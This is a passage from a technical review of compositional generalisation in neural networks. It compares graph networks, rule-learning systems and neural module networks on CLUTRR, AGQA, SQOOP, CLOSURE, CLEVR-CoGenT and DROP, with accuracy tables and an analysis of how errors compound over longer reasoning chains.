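The network that received the relations directly, a graph attention network (GAT), didn't have to read the stories. It represents each person as a node and each stated relation as a link, and each node repeatedly updates its vector using information from its neighbours. On stories of two or three relations without distracting facts, it scored 100%, compared with 63% for MAC and 67% for the best text model.

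The GAT's accuracy fell from 100% to 24% when added facts formed a second, longer route between the two people, although the answer was the same along either route. The GAT in the 2019 experiments updated its nodes only three times, so a person's vector could contain information from at most three links away. In a chain of ten links, information about the middle relations reaches neither of the two people in the query.

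*R5* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead learns explicit rules from short chains and applies them repeatedly. It first finds the paths between the two people and keeps only the relations along each path. It then replaces a neighbouring pair of relations with the single relation they imply, and repeats this until one relation is left.

Suppose Mary is the mother of Lisa, Lisa is the sister of Tom, and Tom is the father of Ann. The path from Mary to Ann is *mother, sister, father*. R5 has learned that *mother* followed by *sister* gives *mother*, so the path becomes *mother, father*. It has also learned that *mother* followed by *father* gives *grandmother*, so Mary is Ann's grandmother. A chain of ten relations takes nine replacements, all of the same kind that R5 learned from chains of two or three.

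R5 has to discover these rules from the final answers. It stores each pair with the relation it combines into and a score for that rule. When it combines a pair it has no rule for, it puts in a placeholder relation. If the chain later ends in a placeholder and the correct answer is *grandmother*, R5 replaces that placeholder with *grandmother* everywhere in its memory. A network guided by a search procedure learns which pair to combine next, with a reward of 1 for the right final relation, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a placeholder.

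Lu and colleagues compared R5 with several other systems that start from the graph. Two of these, GNTP and CTP, are differentiable theorem provers. They begin with the relation to be proved and use learned rules to break it into smaller goals, rather than combining relations from the start of the chain. They adjust the rules by backpropagation. The table gives accuracies for systems trained on chains of two and three relations. The baselines come from the CTP paper, and the GAT and LSTM were tuned on short stories.

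| System | 4 relations | 6 relations | 8 relations | 10 relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNTP | 49% | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| GAT | 91% | 54% | 54% | 45% |
| LSTM over the listed relations | 98% | 88% | 81% | 75% |
| CTP, one of three versions | 99% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| R5 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

Explicit rules are not enough by themselves, since GNTP did worst of all. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 points at ten relations. An ordinary LSTM did much better than the graph network, and Li and Minervini found the same. When they added chains of four to the training set, their LSTM reached 87–92% on chains of ten, depending on how they selected the trained model. But recurrent networks were very sensitive to the order of the facts, so this success may depend on a convenient order that a real story wouldn't provide.

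R5's 97% also depends on how well CLUTRR suits it. The dataset's rules all combine two relations into one, and the training set includes chains of two that show every rule on its own. Lu and colleagues also tested R5 on harder artificial data from the GraphLog benchmark, where some examples are misleading. In a version with chains of up to 15 relations in both training and testing, R5 recovered all the underlying rules but got only 57.5% of the answers right, compared with 19.0% for CTP. In another version, with no chains of two in the training set, R5 recovered 70% of the rules and scored 44.6%.

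R5's accuracy therefore depends on the order in which it applies its rules, as well as on the rules themselves. On one GraphLog dataset, removing the network that chooses the next pair lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 50.2%, although R5 still recovered every rule. Similarly, a module network can fail if it has the right modules but the wrong layout.

CLUTRR remains in use for studies of language models, including *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). Newer systems show the same gap between reading a story and chaining its relations. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a reasoning component attached to a small language model answers every story of five to ten relations correctly when it is given the graph. When the language model has to extract the graph from the text, it gets 88.6% of the stated relations right, but it also reports a relation for 31% of the pairs that the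 story does not connect. The combined system answers only 34.6% of the stories correctly, about the same as the language model alone. Training the part that reads the story raises this to 64.6%.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, list other cases where explicit structure succeeded on larger problems than those used in training, including sorting, adding longer numbers, and the Tower of Hanoi with more disks. All of these tasks have known, exact rules. Marra and colleagues treat the wider benefit as a hypothesis and say researchers should test how it depends on whether the built-in knowledge still holds in the new setting.

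### Reasoning steps in questions about videos

*AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021) is a less tidy test, with questions generated from records of the actions and objects in 9,600 real videos. Answering "What did the person hold after putting a phone somewhere?" requires finding the action with the phone, looking at what follows it, and identifying the object in the person's hand. As in CLEVR, each question has a program, so the number of steps is known.

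In tests of three video models that answer without a question-specific layout (PSAC, HME and HCRN), accuracy fell as the number of reasoning steps rose. A linear fit to the number of steps explained 51% of the variation in accuracy for PSAC, 43% for HCRN and 24% for HME. In a separate test, the models trained on questions with few steps and answered questions with more. They scored 35–48% on questions with two possible answers, no better than guessing, and 28–35% on open questions, where always giving the most common answer scores 14.5%.

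The models were hardly using the videos, so this result may not show trouble with long chains. HCRN scored 47.42% with the videos and 47.00% without them. Some of the apparent effect of length also came from the mix of question types, because all the questions with seven or eight steps had two possible answers, while shorter ones could be open-ended.

*AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) balanced the answers more strictly and analysed questions with two possible answers separately from open questions. As the number of steps increased, accuracy still fell on the two-answer questions but rose on the open ones. Both trends also appeared in versions of the models that never received the video.

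Accuracy on open questions rises with length because the longer questions are easier to guess. Open questions about actions never have more than four steps, and always giving the most common answer scores only 5.0% on them. Open questions about objects nearly all have at least four steps, and the same strategy scores 13.3%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues advise caution in interpreting these trends, and the new results justify a stronger warning. All three models score below 50% on the two-answer questions as a whole, so a change in accuracy with length reveals little about how they carry out a chain of steps. The models did badly on AGQA, but the benchmark can't show that longer chains were the reason.

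### How much do small errors explain?

Long chains should be harder even for a system that handles every step as well as before. Suppose each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the answer. The probability that all *n* steps are right is then:

$$P(\text{all right}) = p^n$$

Small differences in per-step accuracy become large over long chains. A 20-step chain succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% accurate, but only 54% of the time if each step is 97% accurate.

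Real systems break these assumptions, so their accuracy can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. A failed chain can still give the right answer by luck, which on yes/no questions would raise the 54% to about 77%. Errors also tend to occur together, which makes long chains more accurate than predicted. For example, if a cylinder is almost hidden, every step that involves it may fail, while questions about other objects are unaffected. Long chains are less accurate than predicted if each step passes on a slightly blurred result that makes the next step less reliable.

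The formula also provides a rough check on the results above. If a system scores *a* on some chains, compounding alone would give a score of *a* to the power *m* on chains *m* times as long. In the table, the length of a CLUTRR chain is the number of times a system has to combine two relations, which is three for a chain of four relations and nine for a chain of ten. For CLEVR, the table is based on the assumption that long programs are twice as long as short ones.

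| Test | Shorter chains | Predicted for longer chains | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 5 to 6 modules | 91.1% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| CLEVR, short to long | 95.9% | 92.0% | 55.3% |
| CLEVR, planner retuned | 95.6% | 91.4% | 77.8% |
| GAT on CLUTRR, 4 to 10 relations | 91% | 75% | 45% |
| CTP on CLUTRR, 4 to 10 relations | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| R5 on CLUTRR, 4 to 10 relations | 98% | 94% | 97% |
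| MAC on CLUTRR, 3 to 10 relations | 67% | 16% | 32% |

The SHAPES result matches the prediction, but one extra module is too small a change to show whether errors compound or accuracy doesn't drop. CTP falls short of the prediction by about as much as its results vary between runs. R5 does slightly better than predicted, which makes sense for a system that looks up stored rules. A stored rule is right or wrong every time, so using a correct one nine times adds no new chance of error.

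Compounding of the errors that the modules already made on short questions can't explain the CLEVR failure. For compounding alone to lower accuracy from 95.9% to 55.3%, long programs would have to be about fourteen times as long as short ones. The planner's mistake was leaving steps out, so the modules often had fewer chances to go wrong than they would have had with the correct program. Even the loss that remains after retuning would require long programs to be five or six times as long as short ones, so compounding can't fully account for that loss either.

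The graph network also loses far more accuracy than compounding errors would explain. A better explanation is that it runs only three rounds of updates, so some relations never reach the people in the query and can't contribute to the answer.

MAC's accuracy on CLUTRR does not fall the way it would if errors compounded. From 67% on three relations, the formula predicts 55% on four and a steady decline to 16% on ten. The observed accuracy falls to 40% on four and then stays near 30%, well above random guessing among about twenty possible relations. Sinha and colleagues suspect that text models exploit cues such as a person's gender, which would narrow the choice at any chain length.

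Small errors do matter when a system has to read the chain from text. At 88.6% accuracy per relation, the language model in *Attention at Absolute Zero* would read all ten relations in the longest stories correctly only about 30% of the time, so even a perfect reasoner would usually receive a chain with at least one error.

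## Can trained modules be recombined in ways they have not seen?

Even short questions can require combinations of steps that never occurred in training. Module networks are well suited to testing whether a system can handle them, because an experimenter can supply the correct layout and check whether the modules still work in the new arrangement. If they do, most of the full system's errors come from the planner.

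### Letters, digits and unseen pairs

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues built a dataset called SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs) in *Systematic Generalization* (2018). Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains five letters or digits. Each question names an object X, a relation R and an object Y, as in "Is there a letter A left of a letter B?". There are 36 objects and four relations (left of, right of, above and below), which makes 5,040 possible questions. X and Y always appear in the image. When the answer to this example is no, the image also contains another object left of B and another right of A, so a network has to find both A and B to answer reliably.

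The difficulty depends on how many partners each left-hand object has in training. In the hardest version each has only one, so a left-hand A might appear only with K. That leaves 144 training questions, each with about 7,000 images, and 4,896 test questions about the other pairs. In the control version every pair occurs in training.

The module network for this task has three modules, one for each part of the question. Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in two ways:

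```
tree:   R( X(image), Y(image) )
chain:  R( Y( X(image) ) )
```

In the tree, one module looks for X in the image, another looks for Y, and the relation module receives both results. In the chain, each module works on the output of the one before it, and only the first receives the image.

| Model | Errors on unseen pairs, hardest version |
|---|---|
| Module network, tree | almost none |
| MAC | 13.7% |
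| FiLM | 34.7% |
| Module network, chain | close to the 50% of guessing |

When all pairs were in training, MAC and FiLM made less than 1% errors and the chain also had little difficulty, so these models can do the task itself. Bahdanau and colleagues tried the tree with two kinds of module, the residual blocks of Johnson and colleagues and a version of the `find` module from End-to-End Module Networks, and it succeeded with both.

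The layout therefore made nearly all the difference between two networks with the same modules. A likely reason is that the chain's first module has to pass on whatever the later ones will need. If A only ever appears with K in training, the module for A can learn to output the positions of A and K and discard everything else. When a test question pairs A with C, the later modules then lack the position of C. Giving every module in the chain its own copy of the image raised the chain's accuracy to about the level of MAC and FiLM, which fits this explanation. Five separately trained chains also hardly agreed on the test questions, so their answers to new pairs were close to random.

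MAC's average hides two kinds of result. Three of 15 training runs made only about 0.5% errors, while all the FiLM runs made about 30%. To find out what the successful MAC runs had in common, Bahdanau and colleagues looked at the control unit's attention α over the question's words at each step *k*, and measured:

$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X, Y\}} \; \max_{k} \; \frac{\alpha_{k,w}}{1 - \alpha_{k,R}}$$

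κ ignores attention to the relation word. It is close to 1 if one step attends to X and another to Y, and 0 if either object gets no attention at any step. Near-perfect runs always had a κ close to 1. They had in effect learned to look for the two objects separately, as the tree does by design.

More steps made this more likely. MAC's error rate was 28.7% with one step, 13.7% with 12 steps, and 9.1% with 24. Doubling its internal vectors from 128 to 256 numbers lowered the error rate to 4.6%, although results still varied a lot between runs. Separate attention to X and Y isn't the whole explanation, because a MAC with hard-coded attention to those words did worse than the runs that learned it.

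### When the network has to learn the layout

People gave the tree network a lot of help by choosing its layout and deciding which word went to which module. Bahdanau and colleagues then removed each kind of help in turn.

For the layout, they let the network learn a probability for the tree and averaged the answers of both layouts:

$$p(\text{yes}) = p(\text{tree})\,p(\text{yes} \mid \text{tree}) + p(\text{chain})\,p(\text{yes} \mid \text{chain})$$

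The outcome on the hardest version depended mostly on the starting probability:

| Module type | Tree probability at the start | After training | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Both layouts can fit the training questions, so training gives little reason to prefer the one that generalises. In a realistic task, the right layout would rarely start with a probability as high as 0.1, because there are far more than two possible layouts. In the residual network that stayed near 0.5, the tree half was about 99% accurate and the chain half about 60%, so their average was usually right but not confident.

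In the word-assignment experiment, the tree layout stayed fixed and each module learned its own mixture of the question's words, as in End-to-End Module Networks. With one partner per object in training, this network had an error rate of 27.2%, twice that of MAC. With two partners, nine of its ten runs were almost perfect, compared with one of ten for MAC. Given the right layout, a little more variety in the training questions was enough for the learned assignment to work.

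*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) tests SyncNet, a system that uses modules without any layout. SyncNet divides the image's regions among several small recurrent networks, each with its own weights and none with a named function. Each module has a phase, a direction that changes over time, and two modules exchange more information when their phases line up. On the hardest version of SQOOP, SyncNet got 72.9% of the unseen pairs right, 5.1 percentage points more than the next best model in the comparison.

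That is still far below the tree's near-perfect score. Willems and colleagues tested neither MAC nor a neural module network. They left out the module network because, in their reading of the 2018 results, it generalises well only when people supply both the layout and the word assignment. That reading is a little too strong, since `find` modules learned the tree layout when training started with even odds. SyncNet's gain doesn't seem to come from the phases. A version that chose its communication partners by content scored 72.5%, and one whose modules all shared a single set of recurrent weights scored 67.0%, though that drop may partly reflect the smaller number of weights.

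### Familiar phrases in unfamiliar places

SQOOP's questions all have the same structure. The seven CLOSURE tests change the structure by putting matching phrases, such as "the same size as the brown cube", in places where CLEVR's generator never puts them. Each test has 3,600 questions about ordinary CLEVR images. Bahdanau and colleagues trained several models on CLEVR and tested them on CLOSURE without further training.

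The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of these systems. "Tensor modules" are the residual modules of Johnson and colleagues, and "vector modules" are a new design. "Exact executor" is the system of Yi and colleagues, which uses hand-written code to run programs from a learned planner.

| Where the matching phrase occurs | Tensor modules, true programs | Vector modules, true programs | Vector modules, planner's programs | Exact executor, planner's programs | MAC |
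|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a spatial phrase | 98.1 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Inside a spatial phrase | 79.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 76.8 |
| In a comparison of two objects | 90.7 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 65.3 |
| In a comparison, with a spatial phrase | 91.2 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 66.2 |
| After "or" | 44.8 | 91.5 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 |
| After "or", with a spatial phrase | 47.9 | 88.6 | 47.4 | 50.4 | 70.4 |
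| Joined by "and" to a spatial phrase | 64.9 | 86.3 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 63.7 |

An "or" question might ask for the number of "cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object". All three groups of modules, the exact executor and MAC had scored at least 89% on the most similar ordinary CLEVR questions.

The columns separate the planner's errors from the modules' errors. The exact executor makes almost no errors on CLEVR when it has the right program, so its 33.3% on "and" questions reflects the planner's errors. The vector modules fell from 86.3% to 32.5% when the same kind of planner replaced the true programs. When the matching phrase is inside a spatial phrase, the planner does well, but the tensor modules score only 79.3% even with the true program, so those errors come from the modules.

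On the first "or" test, the tensor modules scored 44.8% with the true programs, compared with 94.4% on similar CLEVR questions. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that trained modules can be freely rearranged, because the programs were correct and every module had worked well in training.

Some of the averages in the table cover scores that vary widely between runs. MAC's score on the "and" test has a standard deviation of 25 points, and the planner-based systems vary as much on the "or" tests. MAC's 75.2% also comes from a reimplementation. Hudson and Manning's original code scored 57.8% on the same test, though Bahdanau and colleagues found that using it would have led them to the same conclusions.

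### A narrower interface between modules

Each tensor module passes on 128 numbers for each of 196 image cells, or 25,088 in all. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was too much. With that many numbers, a module can pass on details that only its usual neighbours can use, and those neighbours can come to depend on them. In a new arrangement, the details may be missing or different.

They therefore designed a module that outputs a single vector. Module *i* first takes a learned vector *e* for its function *p*, such as `union`, and the outputs of the one or two modules that feed it. Zeros replace a missing input.

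$$h_c = [\,e(p_i);\; h_{l};\; h_{r}\,]$$

A small network turns this into scaling and shifting numbers, much as FiLM does with the whole question. For each layer *k* = 1, 2:

$$[\beta_k;\, \tilde\gamma_k] = W_2^k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^k h_c + b_1^k) + b_2^k\big), \qquad \gamma_k = 2\tanh(\tilde\gamma_k) + 1$$

The tanh function keeps each γ between −1 and 3, which they needed for stable training. The module then applies these numbers to the image features *h*ₓ in two convolutional layers *U*:

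$$\tilde h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(U_1 * (\gamma_1 \odot h_x + \beta_1)\big)$$

$$\tilde h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(U_2 * (\gamma_2 \odot \tilde h_1 + \beta_2) + h_x\big), \qquad h_i = \mathrm{maxpool}(\tilde h_2)$$

Max pooling reduces the grid to one vector by keeping only the largest value of each feature across the image. The results in the table come from a version that stacks two such blocks before the pooling.

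This design changes three things at once: every module receives the image, all modules share the same convolutions, and the output is a vector. To find out which change mattered, Bahdanau and colleagues tested two variants. One gave the tensor modules direct access to the image, and the other was a version of the new module without the pooling. Both variants fell short on CLOSURE, so the researchers concluded that the pooling plays a key role.

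### Thirty-six examples of each kind

The models may have needed only a few examples from the tests. Bahdanau and colleagues continued training CLEVR-trained models on the CLEVR training set, adding 36 questions from each test, 252 in total, each repeated 300 times.

When given the programs for those questions, the exact executor scored 100% on all seven tests, and the vector modules matched their accuracy on the closest CLEVR questions on six. Both systems did almost as well when the planner had to discover the new programs from right and wrong answers alone, except on the "and" test, where they scored 51.2% and 40.8%. The planner gave the correct "and" programs such a low probability that it never sampled them, so it never received a reward for one.

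MAC has no programs to search for, and backpropagation always gave it a gradient to follow. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 93.0% on the "and" test, but reached only 80.7% and 83.3% on the two comparison tests, where the vector modules scored about 98%. A planner that finds the right program can apply it to every question of that form, whereas MAC improved on six tests, often without solving them, and already scored 99% on the other.

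### New colours on old shapes

CLEVR-CoGenT tests new combinations of shape and colour, rather than new arrangements of steps, by swapping the colour palettes of cubes and cylinders. The module network of Johnson and colleagues, trained with 18,000 programs, fell from 96.6% accuracy on the training palettes to 73.7% on the swapped ones, while an end-to-end attention model fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. The module network was still better overall, but not on questions about an object's shape or colour, which the swap affects most.

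Johnson and colleagues explain that training without red cubes does not force a network to learn that *red* refers to colour and not to shape. The network can treat *red* as a sign that an object isn't a cube without this causing any wrong answers in training. Further training on 30,000 questions with the new palettes raised accuracy on those palettes to 92.7%, but accuracy on the original palettes fell to 76.1%. Johnson and colleagues expected training on both sets of palettes together to largely avoid this loss.

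The modules for colour and shape might be less prone to such confusion if they shared less. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) tested how finely to divide a module network at three stages: the image encoder that produces the features, the modules in the layout, and the final classifier. Each stage could use one network for everything, one for each group of related sub-tasks (all the colour tasks, for example), or one for each sub-task. All the systems received the correct layouts.

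Their main dataset contains handwritten digits that vary in colour, size and lighting, with 450 possible combinations, only some of which occur in training. Every design scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new combinations, the best designs had a separate image encoder for each group of sub-tasks, and some gaps between designs were about 15 points. Splitting only the modules and the classifier into groups helped less. Using separate networks for every sub-task was better than no split but worse than splitting by group. Training on ten times as much data with the same combinations didn't close the gaps.

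They then gave the vector modules eight image encoders, one for each group of CLEVR functions, and tested them on the swapped palettes:

| Accuracy | Vector modules, one image encoder | Vector modules, one encoder per group |
|---|---|---|
| Training palettes | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Swapped palettes | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| Swapped, questions asking for a shape | 40% | 52% |
| Swapped, questions asking for a colour | 60% | 67% |

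The gain is modest. With three shapes, 40% is not much better than guessing, and a system that judged shape from colour would get spheres right and most cubes and cylinders wrong. Even with separate encoders, the shape encoder can still learn to rely on colour, because it receives colour images in which every red block-like object is a cylinder. Yi and colleagues had largely solved the same problem by judging shape from a greyscale image.

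A much larger study, which did not involve question answering, supports the same conclusion. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to name several attributes of a picture, such as shape, size and colour, and tested them on unseen combinations. An answer counted as correct only if every attribute was right. They also varied how many attributes a test picture could share with the nearest training picture. Accuracy generally rose with that number, so scores from two studies of "unseen combinations" can differ greatly depending on how new the combinations are.

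A separate network for each attribute beat the best single network by about 21 points on average, but added three to six times as many weights as the single network had in total. Camposampiero and colleagues then separated only the first layer of the image network and shared the rest across attributes. This added 6% to 16% more weights and raised accuracy by 23 points on average over an ordinary network of the same type. On CLEVR's images, the ordinary network scored 24.7%, the one with a separate first layer 54.3%, and the fully separate networks 54.0%. Even the two better designs got nearly half of the new combinations wrong, although the models had labels for every attribute. Like D'Amario and colleagues, Camposampiero and colleagues found that separation early in image processing helps.

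### Modules made from transformers

The module networks described so far use convolutions, but most current vision and language systems use transformers. A transformer represents a picture as a list of vectors called tokens and uses attention to update each token with information from all the others. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022) built each module from one or two transformer layers. The question "How many red squares are there?" becomes the program `FILTER(square)`, `FILTER(red)`, `COUNT`, and the three modules are stacked in that order. Each module passes its transformed image tokens to the next, along with an extra token that the classifier uses to predict the answer. For programs with two branches, they also tried a tree structure, which runs the branches separately and then merges them.

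On CLOSURE, an ordinary 12-layer transformer trained on CLEVR scored 57.4%, compared with 97.4% on CLEVR itself. The transformer modules improved on its CLOSURE score by more than 30%, a result Yamada and colleagues describe as state of the art. The comparison is slightly uneven because the modules received the correct program, while the ordinary transformer received the question. A fairer baseline is the transformer that Yamada and colleagues trained on the same programs, written out as a list of tokens.

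On the swapped palettes, that baseline did slightly better than the transformer modules. Even the ordinary transformer reached 78.9%, well ahead of the vector modules. So choosing the network's structure from the program helped with new arrangements of steps but not with new pairings of shape and colour, because a program contains no information about how to tell a red cube from a red cylinder.

### Why SQOOP and CLOSURE disagree

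Tree-shaped networks of residual modules generalised almost perfectly on SQOOP, but modules of the same kind failed on CLOSURE even when given the correct programs. Bahdanau and colleagues noticed the conflict and left its cause to future work.

One plausible cause is that SQOOP's test questions change the words in a layout, while CLOSURE's change the connections between modules. Every SQOOP question uses the same tree, so in training the relation module always receives the results of two object modules, and test questions only introduce new pairs of objects. In CLOSURE's "or" tests, a `union` module must merge a set produced by a matching step such as `same_size`, but in training the only relational steps that led into a `union` were spatial.

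An appendix by D'Amario and colleagues supports this. They ran the vector modules with eight image encoders on CLOSURE, and accuracy fell on all seven tests, from 91.5% to 70.3% on the first "or" test. This was the only experiment in their paper where separate encoders didn't help, and the only one where layouts differed between training and test. They suggest that more separate parts allow more possible networks, so the networks built for new layouts may differ more from those in training.

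The tree networks' near-perfect score on SQOOP is also fragile. When D'Amario and colleagues put only the two objects from the question into each training image, so that each object only appeared alongside one other, the tree networks' accuracy fell from above 99% to 84% with `find` modules and 88.5% with residual ones. MAC fell from 84% to 66%. The modules can handle new pairs of words if the training images are varied enough, but they are less reliable when the images are new too.

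The narrow interface cannot fully explain success on CLOSURE. Passing less information fixed the residual modules, but the network with eight encoders also passes only vectors between modules, and it did much worse. Transformer modules did very well even though they pass about 150 tokens of 768 numbers each, far more than the tensor modules do.

### Does a fixed inventory do the damage?

Part of Hudson and Manning's case for MAC was that a fixed collection of specialised modules in a rigid layout makes a system less able to generalise. These tests separate the effect of the fixed modules from that of the rigid layout.

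The rigid layout causes trouble when a network has to produce it. Averaged over the seven CLOSURE tests, the vector modules scored 94.4% with the true programs and 75.6% with the planner's programs. MAC, which uses no programs, scored 73.8%, but it did much better than the modules with the planner's programs on the three tests with "and" or "or", where the planner failed. On SQOOP, the network that had to learn which word went to which module also did worse than MAC when training was least varied.

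The evidence against the fixed inventory is much weaker. With the right layout, the tree network solved the version of SQOOP that MAC mostly failed, and the vector modules beat MAC on six of the seven CLOSURE tests and were about level with it on the seventh. But all these questions use only steps that the inventory covers, so these results don't measure how much harm a missing module does.

The comparison is also not strictly between modules and a single cell, because the vector modules share all their convolutional weights and differ only in the function's learned vector and the incoming results. They are closer to a single cell that receives a different instruction at each step than to the separate detectors of the first module networks. Unlike MAC, they have an explicit layout that determines which earlier results each step receives.

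## Do modules compute what their names say?

On CLOSURE, some modules failed in new arrangements even when given the correct program, possibly because they had learned to compute something other than what their names suggest.

The question "How many black dogs are there?" can be written as the program `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. In a picture with three dogs, two of them black, `find` should mark all three and `filter` should remove one. But if `find` marks only the black dogs and `filter` passes them on unchanged, the count is still two, so training on answers alone can't distinguish the two versions. In `count(find[dogs])`, however, the faulty `find` would give a count of two instead of three.

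The first module networks had some protection against modules computing something other than what their names say. `attend[circle]` received the same input regardless of the rest of the question, so a shortcut that worked in one layout caused wrong answers in others. Later systems often represent the question with a pretrained transformer such as BERT, which gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. The vector for "dogs" can then encode that the question is about black dogs. With the same weights, `find` can mark black dogs for one question and all dogs for another, and training does not determine what it will do for a new kind of question.

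### Module networks for text

Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, built modules for DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages, many of them on football games or history. Their program for "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" is:

```
relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))
```

Instead of marking parts of an image, most modules spread attention over the words of the passage:

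| Module | Input → output | Task |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | question words → passage words | locate the field goals |
| `filter` | question and passage words → passage words | keep those in the second quarter |
| `relocate` | question and passage words → passage words | move from a field goal to its kicker |
| `find-num`, `find-date` | passage words → numbers or dates | get the number or date that belongs to an event |
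| `find-max-num`, `find-min-num` | passage words → passage words | pick the event with the largest or smallest number |
| `compare-num-lt`, `compare-date-lt` | two sets of passage words → passage words | pick the event with the smaller number or earlier date |
| `time-diff` | two sets of passage words → years | subtract one event's date from the other's |
| `count` | passage words → a number from 0 to 9 | count the events |
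| `span` | passage words → answer text | turn attention into a phrase |

The planner is a recurrent network that can only write programs in which each module receives the type of input it expects.

Counting and comparing are easy for ordinary code, but backpropagation needs smooth versions of them. The first module networks could count by adding up an attention map. Here the attention always sums to one, so the total is no help, and `count` has to detect separate stretches of attention instead. For the weights 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.4 it should return two. The module multiplies the weights by 1, 2, 5 and 10, and a recurrent network reads the four scaled copies and gives each word a score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to a value *c*ᵥ, which the module turns into probabilities for the counts from 0 to 9:

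$$p(c) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c - c_v)^2}{2v^2}\right), \qquad v = 0.5$$

If *c*ᵥ is exactly 2, the count 2 gets a probability of 0.79, and 1 and 3 get 0.11 each.

To compare dates, the module first gets a probability distribution over the passage's dates for each event, *D*₁ and *D*₂. It then adds up the probability of every pair in which the first date is earlier:

$$p(D_1 < D_2) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathbb{1}[d_i < d_j]\, D_1^i D_2^j$$

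Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first event is dated 1642 with probability 0.8 and 1651 with probability 0.2, and the second is dated 1648 with probability 0.9 and 1642 with probability 0.1. The first event is earlier with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the second is earlier with probability 0.2. The output is 0.72 times the first event's attention plus 0.2 times the second's. `time-diff` sums over pairs of dates in the same way, so it gives a six-year gap a probability of 0.72.

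`find-max-num` computes the probability that each number would be the largest of three drawn from the distribution. If a passage mentions field goals of 22, 35 and 48 yards and `find` spreads its attention evenly over them, 48 gets a probability of 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70. If `find` attends only to the 48-yard field goal, the probability is 1. Training on the answer therefore favours a `find` module that picks the longest field goal by itself.

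### The extra training signals

Answers alone were not enough to train this system, so Gupta and colleagues added three further signals. One is a loss based on the idea that an event's number, date or kicker usually appears near it in the text. For numbers, with *A* as the attention from word *i* to the number at position *n*ⱼ, it is:

$$H = -\sum_i \log \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\,|n_j - i| \le 10\,\big]\, A_{ij}$$

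The loss needs no labels and falls as more attention goes to numbers within ten words. Without it, F1, a score for the overlap between the given and correct answers, fell from 73.1 to 57.3 for the version with a recurrent encoder, and training diverged for the BERT version.

They also wrote rules that supplied programs for 2,000 of the 20,000 training questions. For 1,000 of these, other rules supplied the output of `find-num` or `find-date`. Given a question about the shortest touchdown, a rule finds every "touchdown" in the passage and takes the number nearest to each. This trains `find-num` on all the touchdowns, while the answer gives feedback only on the shortest. Supervising these outputs raised F1 by about one point.

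The experiments cover about a quarter of DROP. Gupta and colleagues selected questions by their opening words to get the types their modules could handle: comparing dates or numbers, computing the time between dates, extracting a number or a phrase, and counting. On the 1,800 test questions, the BERT version scored 77.4, against 76.5 for MTMSN, a BERT-based reader without an explicit layout. It did much better on number comparisons (92.7 against 85.1) and worse on counting (55.7 against 61.6). Counting questions give especially weak feedback, because the answer "three" doesn't show which three events the system should have found.

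### Checking the output of each module

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name, a property the paper calls module-wise faithfulness. The tests used the correct programs, so planner errors could not affect the result.

Their image task, NLVR2, is to decide whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true. An object detector proposes boxes, and each module gives every box a probability. The researchers drew the correct boxes for 536 examples. They treated boxes with a probability above 0.5 as the module's choices and counted a choice as correct if it overlapped enough with a drawn box. The F1 score combines the share of chosen boxes that are correct with the share of drawn boxes that the module found. Because the detector misses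 some objects, even perfect modules would score only 0.89.

| System | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules, flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, counter that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules, small graph-based counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, `find` and `filter` pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
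| The same, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counter receives the image features as well as the boxes' probabilities, so it can do the work of `find` and `filter` itself. In one example, it returned the correct count of three even though `find` had given most boxes meaningless probabilities. A counter that only adds up probabilities can't compensate for such errors, and it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap. The graph-based counter has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes.

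Hiding the words that a module isn't using keeps the rest of the sentence from influencing its output. Before this change, `find[llamas]` missed every llama in one picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas was eating. Subramanian and colleagues also pretrained on GQA questions with labelled boxes. Together, the two changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

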